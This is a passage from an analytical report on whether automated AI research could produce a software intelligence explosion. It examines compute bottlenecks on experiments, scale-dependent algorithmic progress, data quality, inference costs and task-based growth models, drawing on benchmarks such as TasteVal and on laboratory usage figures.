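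How much this helps depends on how much less compute each experiment needs as algorithms become more efficient. Suppose that when algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run 2^g times as many useful experiments. With a two-thirds weight on experiments, the corrected return to research is r(1+2g)/3. For an r of 1.2, it is 0.4 if experiments need as much compute as before (g = 0) and 1.2 if each doubling of efficiency halves the compute they need (g = 1). It exceeds 1 when g is above 0.75, meaning that each doubling of efficiency allows more than about 1.7 times as many experiments. If g is 1, σ does not matter, because doubling both labour and experiments doubles research effort at any σ.

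A sceptic can answer that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as frontier training runs. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the largest training run and for a test run by the same proportion. If a developer uses the freed compute to train a stronger model, the tests must grow with it, and g stays at zero. The developer could run more tests by holding its best model at the same capability for a while, but that would delay the stronger AI researchers that the feedback loop depends on.

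Davidson replies that if this objection were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed down. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run fell sharply, but algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against the extreme case of σ = 0, but it doesn't show that a laboratory could do without growing compute, because staff and total compute both grew quickly over the same decade. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the estimated software progress may have come from the growth in compute, or been possible only because of it.

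### Better researchers

Economic estimates of σ measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, but Davidson objects that AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. A better researcher can choose a more informative experiment or stop a hopeless one early. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster.

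*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark released in October 2026, is the first direct test of this argument. It measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. The model under test proposes each experiment, and a separate coding model, the same in every run, carries it out. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

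The score is a multiplier on experimental compute. A model has a multiplier of 2 if it needs 20 hours of chip time to match a result that took the expert 40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), while 2023's GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03. Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). On these tasks, better researchers replace experimental compute.

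The final results improved more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared scores at the end of the full budget, the models' scores relative to the expert doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Reaching the expert's result in half the time is valuable, but it doesn't mean the models can find something twice as good. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions and found no component that was absent from the published literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this may partly reflect the size of the tasks.

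The tasks are also easier to test than work at the frontier, since scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and everything fits on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also found that models are worse than experts at judging the significance of results. The best human researchers measured how much a result varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while the model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. If the three-month trend carried over to frontier research, it would be a strong reason to expect acceleration. In what Jaffe and Sherburn call a naive extrapolation, adding their trend to the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, raises the probability that better experimental judgement alone sustains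 an acceleration from 51% to 88%.

### Small runs and other routes

Researchers might also avoid the bottleneck by testing ideas on small models and predicting how they will work on large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, being able to extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run multiplies the number of useful experiments by a thousand. A fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs, because it only raises the starting level. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller runs could replace large ones.

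*MLS-Bench* (2026) includes a test of this skill. Five AI agents worked on five tasks in language-model training. Normally each agent could make three full training runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In this test, it could instead split the compute for the first two runs among experiments of any size. The agents had more options, but their results generally got worse. They struggled to choose informative experiments and to judge which findings would hold at a larger scale. The benchmark dates from May 2026, before the latest models in TasteVal, and newer agents may be better at this. Whether small runs can replace large ones also depends on the algorithms, since some improvements only show their value at scale.

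Davidson's broadest reply is that AI progress has many sources. Developers might improve the software around a model or have models produce better training data, neither of which necessarily requires large experiments. The CES function assumes that the weakest part of the research process limits the whole. Davidson thinks laboratories would instead move their effort to whichever route needs the least compute.

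An easy route to progress does not help for long if progress also depends on the hard ones. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each account for half of total compute use. If AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that process ends up needing no compute. The case for relying on easy routes is stronger when the routes can completely replace each other, but nobody has measured how much AI progress comes from such routes.

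### Davidson's odds

Davidson also thinks that the ceilings are implausibly low. He finds it hard to believe that unlimited, superhumanly able researchers could speed up software progress by at most tenfold, and somewhat hard to believe that the limit is thirtyfold. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling. He also notes that economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The economic estimates are therefore unreliable, and the true ceiling could be lower or higher than they suggest.

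Within his range, Davidson expects compute to make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table of ceilings suggests it would matter earlier. With 900 times the labour, research effort rises 30-fold at ρ = 0 but only tenfold at ρ = −0.2. With 100,000 times the labour, the increases are 316-fold and 20-fold.

He gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. By this he means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At the recent pace of about 3-fold a year, algorithmic progress would take more than ten years to produce that gain. The definition therefore excludes a longer, slower acceleration, as well as a brief speed-up that raises efficiency only a thousandfold.

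### Experiments on the research process

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of historical data will add little, so they call for experiments. One proposal is to give researchers compute budgets at random and compare how much each group discovers. Another is to develop algorithms on small training runs and measure how well they work on large ones. They also want to distinguish gains due to better data from gains due to better algorithms. They note that a test at the frontier needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

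As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have randomised compute budgets among human researchers. The closest evidence is an experiment in TasteVal that measures how far extra thinking by AI researchers can replace chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at its highest effort setting and did not let it sit idle between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (units of text) or the current experiment had finished. The model began to predict results, state when it would abandon an experiment, and search the literature more widely. It matched its earlier results with about 28% less chip time, but the total cost of a run rose by 53%. The 95% interval for compute efficiency runs from 0.86 to 2.18 times the original, so the result is consistent with no gain.

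Researchers would have to vary labour and compute separately over a wide range to estimate σ. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing AI agents that try to improve AI models, makes this possible at small scale. The agent has a fixed budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and the experimenter can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. Running weaker and stronger agents at several budgets would show whether the stronger ones have as large an advantage when compute is scarce.

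## Algorithms that pay off only in larger training runs

Automated researchers might find better algorithms quickly but gain little from them if the algorithms only work well in training runs larger than the available chips allow. Most growth models rule this out because they multiply algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T, whatever the size of the run. In these models, a laboratory that can't get more chips can make up for the shortage entirely with better software. Modellers also rely on this assumption when they assign a doubling of algorithmic efficiency 4.5 ECI points, the same as a doubling of training compute.

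### Progress as whatever compute does not explain

Researchers can estimate the compute used in a training run, but they cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They usually attribute to algorithms any improvement that growth in compute does not explain. In the simplest version, which Cunningham and colleagues set out in an appendix, capability C is algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T, so A = C/T. If capability grew 30-fold while training compute grew tenfold, they would attribute the remaining factor of three to algorithms. Economists estimate technological progress the same way, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain.

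This calculation goes wrong when an algorithm's advantage depends on scale. Suppose a new design halves the compute a model needs in a small run, but cuts it to a tenth in a run a thousand times larger. As developers move from small runs to large ones, A appears to rise fivefold, although nobody has invented anything new. Models with better algorithms also tend to be trained with more compute, which makes the effects of algorithms and compute hard to separate. Parker Whitfill found in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce estimates of past algorithmic progress about tenfold.

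### Which improvements gained most with scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that total from individual improvements.

One set of experiments used a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. The experiments replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. No single replacement doubled the compute needed. The gains from modern components also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains for four components predicted a 3.4-fold improvement in efficiency, but changing all four at once improved it only 1.33-fold.

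Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes to see which gains grew with scale. They compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading design for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. In the smallest runs, an LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as a modern transformer. To reach a higher accuracy, which took larger runs, it needed 26 times as much. They extended both trend lines to 2 × 10^23 operations, which they take as the size of a frontier run in 2025.

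The other gain that grew with scale came from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues used a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and training data should grow in proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published formulas that the two rules give similar results near 10^20 operations and diverge above that.

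| Change | Gain at small scale | Gain at 2 × 10^23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 4.7-fold | 846-fold |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | Little near 10^20 operations | Nearly 10-fold |
| Mixture of experts (only parts of the network process each piece of text) | 2-fold, from other studies | 2-fold, assumed constant |
| Four later refinements of the transformer | 1.33-fold | 1.33-fold, assumed constant |

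The gains in the last column multiply to about 21,400-fold. The first two rows together contribute a factor of about 8,000, and the other two together contribute less than 3. The equivalent total for 2012 to 2023 was 6,930-fold, which a later version of the paper lowers to 3,360-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the gap as 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over eleven years, those rates compound to about 100-fold and 22,000-fold. The 100-fold gain is an upper limit, because Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than that at small scale. Their own frontier total works out at 2.2-fold a year, or 2.1-fold after the revision. The much lower rate of 1.09-fold a year, mentioned earlier, leaves out the transformer.

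The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Suppose developers train the same kind of transformer every year, using more compute each time. Their algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

All the frontier figures extrapolate roughly a millionfold in compute beyond the largest transformers in these experiments, which had 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured results near the small end fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from about 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. Better settings for large LSTMs could also narrow the gap, since few researchers have tried to scale them up. Earlier studies conflict on whether architecture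 changes the slope at all. One found that it does in speech models, but another found little difference between transformers and hybrids of the two designs. The evidence that small models have gained much less than the headline figures suggest is firmer, because it needs no extrapolation.

### Better algorithms on a fixed training budget

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula, C = min(A,T)·T, to illustrate how algorithms that pay off only in larger training runs could limit a software intelligence explosion. Better algorithms raise capability (C) only until algorithm quality (A) reaches training compute (T). The table compares this formula with the usual one when training compute is fixed at 100.

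| A | C = A·T | C = min(A,T)·T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability tenfold under both formulas. Under the second, raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the runs are too small to use the better algorithms. If the laboratory later doubles its training compute to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000 without any new research. Historical data would then look like steady algorithmic progress. An economist who divided C by T would conclude that A had doubled along with compute, even though the algorithms had not changed.

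The measured case is much milder. Gundlach and colleagues found a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency from 2017 to 2025. James Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) compares this with the 155-fold gain they would have found if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of that slower progress would have come from the transformer.

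The return to research, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so r halves if efficiency improves half as fast at constant training compute. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models would then fall from 1.89 to about 0.95, even before any correction for scarce experiments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". But halving Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2 would count part of the effect twice, because that value already allows for the loss of easy discoveries at new scales.

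The share of progress that depends on scale may be higher than these figures imply. Tillman cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, compared with the 2-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute. Tillman also suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers depends on scale, because a model must solve some problems before training can reward it for doing so, but he knows of no clean measurement of this.

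Cunningham and colleagues reply in the same appendix that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. They had little reason to look for algorithms that would need far more compute than they could get, and no way to test them. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers could instead look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that incentives shape the direction of research.

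The small gains at small scale are some evidence against this reply, since academics with few chips have long had a reason to look for such algorithms. But academics have had far fewer resources than the large companies, so we can't infer from their record what a deliberate search by millions of AI researchers would find. A leading laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could also still train at its current scale and look for algorithms that work well there.

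Tillman adds that past progress predicts future progress less well if each scale of compute has its own set of useful algorithms. An acceleration that began with training runs of 10^32 operations could use algorithms that are useless at 10^27. He therefore thinks scale-dependence could make a software intelligence explosion less or more likely. The first possibility has more support because it follows from measured gains, while the second depends on algorithms nobody has discovered.

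### Better data counted as better algorithms

Even at a fixed scale, algorithms account for only part of the progress that compute doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of this progress came from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) likewise says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, since the measure covers both data and algorithms.

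Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which he says has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests used to measure performance. Laboratories also pay experts to write problems and worked answers, and they build practice environments that imitate real websites and software. Millidge argues from experience in the field and calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes". As a test, he proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

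Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of the two. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text from pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. Patel and Han scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. With 10^19 operations per run, the newest data made training 12 times more efficient, and the newest design made it 3.7 times more efficient.

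This supports Millidge at small scale. But the new data and the new design together gave only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying their separate figures would give 44-fold. That yearly rate is close to the 1.5-fold ceiling that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models without varying the data. It is also about half the usual frontier estimate of 3-fold a year. Patel and Han name scale-dependence as one likely reason, along with their choice of benchmarks and the improvements they left out.

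The split between data and design may be very different at the frontier, where runs are at least 20,000 times larger. Patel and Han point out that a small model needs carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, while a large one can learn from much more of the web. Tillman cites a study in which filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Many improvements to model design keep very large runs stable or fit them into memory, benefits that a small test can't measure. The choice of benchmark also affects the results. A collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions did worse than the Reddit-linked pages, probably because the tests were in everyday English.

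### Whether AI can make the data

If better data drove much of past progress, an acceleration on fixed chips would need a continuing supply of better data. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selected from the same web archive, and filtering cannot enlarge that archive. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to give a one-time boost, but think AI systems could help create data and environments for later stages of training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by Patel and Han, says that automated researchers could test many past data improvements simply by training models on different versions of the data and comparing the results. Data progress might therefore speed up along with the rest of AI research.

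Forethought's article on data bottlenecks considers where training data will come from once AI systems are better than any human expert. Developers can now record experts at work or ask a model to rebuild software that people have written, but AI systems that surpass experts will have to create superior examples themselves. Reinforcement learning can already take a model beyond human examples, and a model can also produce better answers by thinking for longer and then learn from them. A technique that AI invents would also lack examples at first, whereas current models understand the transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs. AI systems would have to write a large and varied set of examples before the next model could use the technique well.

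Forethought expects these problems to slow a software intelligence explosion, probably by less than a factor of two, without stopping the acceleration. It reasons that if every step takes 50% longer, each can still take less time than the one before. In the growth equation, this slowdown lowers δ and leaves r unchanged, but only if it lengthens every step by the same proportion. If each further gain in data quality takes more thinking than the last, r falls as well, and on a fixed stock of chips the thinking uses compute that could otherwise go to experiments or to running more AI researchers.

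## Compute for running automated researchers

An automated researcher occupies chips for as long as it works. If a laboratory sets aside 10,000 chips for automated research and each copy of its model needs ten, it can run 1,000 copies. To run 2,000, it must halve the compute each copy needs or take another 10,000 chips from training, experiments or customers.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

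The growth equation used so far treats research effort R as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, and enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong model. Tadepalli objects that the equation implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

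Tadepalli avoids this with a task-based model, which Aghion, Jones and Jones developed to study automation across the economy. In this model, research consists of many different tasks, and people can do all of them but AI can do only some. Running more copies of an AI does not help with a task it cannot do. Within a single task, quantity can still make up for quality, so several adequate pieces of work count the same as one outstanding piece. Tadepalli finds this assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

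In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the output per unit of compute on those tasks. These definitions differ from everyday use. If an AI system learns to write better code with the same compute, on a task it could already do, its efficiency has risen but its capability has not.

### Why both must improve

The supply of AI labour, measured in equivalent human researchers, is the number of chips multiplied by efficiency. The table uses Tadepalli's formula for total research output, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. Each entry is a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

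| AI labour as a multiple of human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

If efficiency improves but capability does not, output moves down a column and levels off. With half of the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour raises output only 5.9-fold, because people still have to do the other half. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a small example, in which human review became the constraint as Anthropic's model Claude wrote more of the company's code.

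If capability improves but efficiency does not, output moves along a row of the table. With AI labour equal to human labour, output doubles by the time AI can do half of the tasks, then stops rising. Automating more tasks leaves less compute for each one. Eventually people go back to doing some tasks that AI could do, because the laboratory has too few chips to do them all with AI.

Output therefore has two upper limits. It cannot exceed human labour L plus AI labour X, and it cannot exceed L/(1−a)^(1/(1−σ)), where a is the share of tasks that AI can do. As the level of technology A rises, Tadepalli assumes that efficiency grows in proportion to A^η and that the human-only share of tasks shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). With λ and β as before, an explosion requires two ratios to exceed 1:

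efficiency: r_E = λη/β

capability: r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The lower ratio eventually determines whether progress accelerates. In this model, the share of tasks that only humans can do approaches zero but never reaches it, whereas both Forethought and Davidson and Houlden assume full automation at the start. An explosion is still possible if that share shrinks fast enough.

Over a period of steady growth, both ratios can be estimated from growth rates. The efficiency ratio, like r earlier, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. The capability ratio is the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, divided by 1−σ times the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli uses these six inputs, with rates continuously compounded:

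| Input | Central value | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Four published estimates, with half the weight on inference prices |
| Growth in research effort | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Staff numbers at OpenAI and other frontier laboratories |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR, which found a doubling every 131 days since 2023 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Whitfill and colleagues' split between algorithms and training compute |
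| Tail index k, which describes how common long tasks are | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Human completion times on METR's tasks |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation and growth |

### The falling cost of inference

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast the cost of a fixed level of performance falls in *The Price of Progress*. They collected prices per token from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of completing the whole test. The price per token alone can mislead, because models that reason at length may cost less per token but generate many more tokens.

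The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the central estimate was a factor of 4.7 a year. That estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% interval includes the possibility that costs rose.

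To separate algorithmic progress from cheaper chips and lower profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The cost of reaching a fixed GPQA Diamond score with them fell 4.6-fold a year. Removing hardware improvements leaves the 3.2-fold gain mentioned earlier, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. That adjustment assumes hardware costs fall by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. But the Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Using that factor would raise the algorithmic gain to about 3.5-fold.

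The choice of models matters much more. Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, because a sensible buyer would not choose it. When they included every open-weight model, the cost of a fixed score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Hardware improvements alone would have lowered it more, so they estimated that algorithmic efficiency changed 0.85-fold a year, a slight loss (90% interval 0.43 to 1.70). The narrower sample is more relevant here because a laboratory would run its automated researchers on the best model for the price. But keeping only models that improve on price or score probably overstates progress.

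Costs also fell at different rates for different levels of performance, 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. If research follows the same pattern, AI labour gets cheaper fastest on the tasks that AI has only recently become able to do, whereas Tadepalli's model uses a single rate for all automated tasks.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, models improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, though the difference was much smaller in mathematics and software. Some of the capability gain has therefore come with more inference per task. With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory would have to run fewer copies to use more inference on each task. Tadepalli removes the part of capability growth due to training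 compute but makes no similar correction for inference.

More recent evidence comes mainly from AI companies. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* claims that GPT‑5.6 Terra matches GPT‑5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. The price doesn't show how much of the saving comes from algorithms and how much from hardware or a lower margin.

Because the price data cover few models and a short period, Tadepalli combines them with three estimates from training. A 3.2-fold yearly gain in inference is a growth rate of 1.17, which receives half the weight. The other half is split equally between 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition and 0.09 for language-model improvements that do not depend on scale. The weighted average is 0.92, so the efficiency ratio is:

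0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The lowest estimate, 0.09, has a large effect on this result. Without it, and with its weight shared between the other two training estimates, the ratio would be 1.24. Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, reflects the uncertainty within each source but not the disagreement between sources. The simulation therefore almost never draws a value as low as 0.09, even though 0.09 is one of the four estimates averaged.

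### From time horizons to automated work

The capability ratio is harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it, but they published only overall shares. Tadepalli therefore estimates the automated share from time horizons.

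The method assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on how long a skilled person needs for it, and that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. For long tasks, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail, which means the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). When k is 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do half of the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20%, and a second would reduce it to 8%.

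Multiplying k by the software-driven growth of the time horizon gives the rate at which the human-only share shrinks. The capability ratio is then:

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.47

Here 0.39 is 1−σ. Tadepalli reports 3.45, and the small difference comes from rounding. Human-only tasks limit output, and at this value each doubling of cumulative research effort raises that limit about 11-fold. Actual output rises by less unless AI labour also grows.

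Real models' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, reaching 50% at the time horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed that an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. It would then succeed on 71% of tasks half as long as its horizon and 25% of tasks twice as long. This gradual decline may not matter much, because the ratio depends only on how fast the horizon grows, and METR found the same doubling time at 50% and 80% success.

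The assumption that a task's length determines its difficulty is less secure. METR's tasks have clear goals, automatic scoring and little outside context. They average 3.2 on its 16-point messiness scale, and none scores above 8. Real research also includes decisions that take a person little time but require a lot of judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a very small part of what the agents wrote. Many tasks of that length are therefore partly automated, a category Tadepalli's model does not include.

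Evidence for the Pareto tail is limited. Tadepalli fits it to METR tasks longer than four hours, of which only 15 have measured completion times, the longest being 18.5 hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52, and each doubling of the time horizon then automates only 30% of the remaining work. A study of open-source developers gives a higher k of 1.87, but its organisers asked for tasks of at most two hours, which made long tasks look rarer than they are. None of these samples is meant to represent the work of an AI laboratory.

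Nobody has estimated σ for AI research tasks either. The central value comes from a model of the whole economy. Setting either k to 0.52 or σ to 0 lowers the capability ratio to about 1.4, which is still enough for an explosion. Doing both lowers it to about 0.5.

### The simulation and its limits

Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the capability ratio exceeded 1 in 37%, only the efficiency ratio did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%.

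The 49% figure is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The data are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. Staff growth is measured mainly from late 2022, but the inference prices begin in April 2024.

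Efficiency was the lower ratio in 80% of draws. This finding is more robust because it does not depend on whether either ratio exceeds 1, or on the uncertain growth rate of research effort, which appears in both ratios and cancels out when they are compared.

Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and the rest comes from interactions between efficiency growth and those inputs. The tail index k accounts for only 2%, but the simulation varies k only within its range and does not test whether task length is a good measure of difficulty.

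At the central estimate, a 6% reduction in the efficiency ratio would prevent an explosion. Tadepalli therefore suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI progress could target efficiency before capability. But the ratio's 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a 6% cut could be unnecessary or far too small.

The model also leaves out limits from experimental and training compute. If labour has only a one-third weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, and the number of experiments is fixed, the efficiency ratio falls from 1.07 to about 0.36. However, the model could also understate the chance of an explosion, because it would count AI that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task. Other forecasts treat superhuman research judgement as a major source of acceleration.

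### Inference inside the laboratories

A laboratory can increase its AI labour without better software by giving automated research a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a product announcement from July, reports that the company's internal agents used about 22 times as many tokens while the share of research compute used for coding inference made the 100-fold rise mentioned earlier. OpenAI cautions that these figures alone do not measure research progress.

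Growth of this kind cannot last on a fixed stock of chips. If coding inference now takes 10% of research compute, its share can grow at most tenfold, and only if training and experiments stop. After that, AI labour can grow only as fast as efficiency improves.

The median researcher at OpenAI used 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. OpenAI reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, which would come to more than $150,000 over 250 working days. A tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 a day. These figures cover everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

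The software developer Simon Willison noticed a sudden rise in OpenAI's chart of median spending. The line is close to zero in February, reaches about $150 a day in June, and climbs from late July to about $600 (Willison, 2026). His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT‑6 Astra. If so, a better model raised the demand for inference, perhaps because researchers could give it more of their work.

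In mid-August, the agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time, AI labour would be 3.1 times human labour, and Tadepalli's model would limit research output to 4.1 times what the staff could produce alone. Nobody has measured how much an agent's hour is worth, but the frequent need for human intervention suggests that it is often worth less than a researcher's.

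Laboratories appear able to reassign chips within days. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Although this shift was between models rather than from experiments to inference, it suggests that a laboratory short of chips for its AI researchers could take some from experiments, which would worsen the experimental bottleneck.

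Outsiders still cannot calculate how much compute automated researchers use. OpenAI's figures for individual researchers do not include the total cost or the number of chips. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures, including capital's share of spending on AI research. That share should rise as laboratories spend more on chips relative to salaries, whether the chips run automated researchers or experiments. Laboratories would therefore need to report inference separately to show how much AI labour they use.

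## How fast compute itself can grow

Models of a software intelligence explosion hold the number of chips fixed, but Epoch AI estimates that the real supply grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months.

Steady growth in chips matters even if AI does nothing to speed it up. Take the earlier example of a laboratory in which AI does all the research, with λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and a one-third weight on labour. On fixed chips its progress slows down, because r is only 0.4. Now let the laboratory's compute grow at a steady rate g_C, with constant shares going to experiments and to automated researchers. Research effort then grows at g_C + g_A/3, where g_A is the growth rate of efficiency, because better software lets each chip do more research work. Efficiency settles at the rate where the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of new ideas:

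0.6 (g_C + g_A/3) = 0.5 g_A, so g_A = 2 g_C

If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, efficiency grows about 11-fold a year, compared with roughly 3-fold in recent years. If compute grows only 1.8-fold a year, efficiency grows about 3.2-fold. Progress does not keep accelerating in either case. But with these partly invented values, a laboratory whose software feedback loop is much too weak for an explosion can still improve its algorithms far faster than people do now, for as long as its chip supply keeps growing.

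Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Chip growth of 3.3-fold a year would multiply this automated workforce 100-fold in just under four years, even without better software. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

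### Three loops through hardware

AI can also raise the growth rate of compute itself, in three ways.

| Loop | What AI contributes | What has to happen next | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
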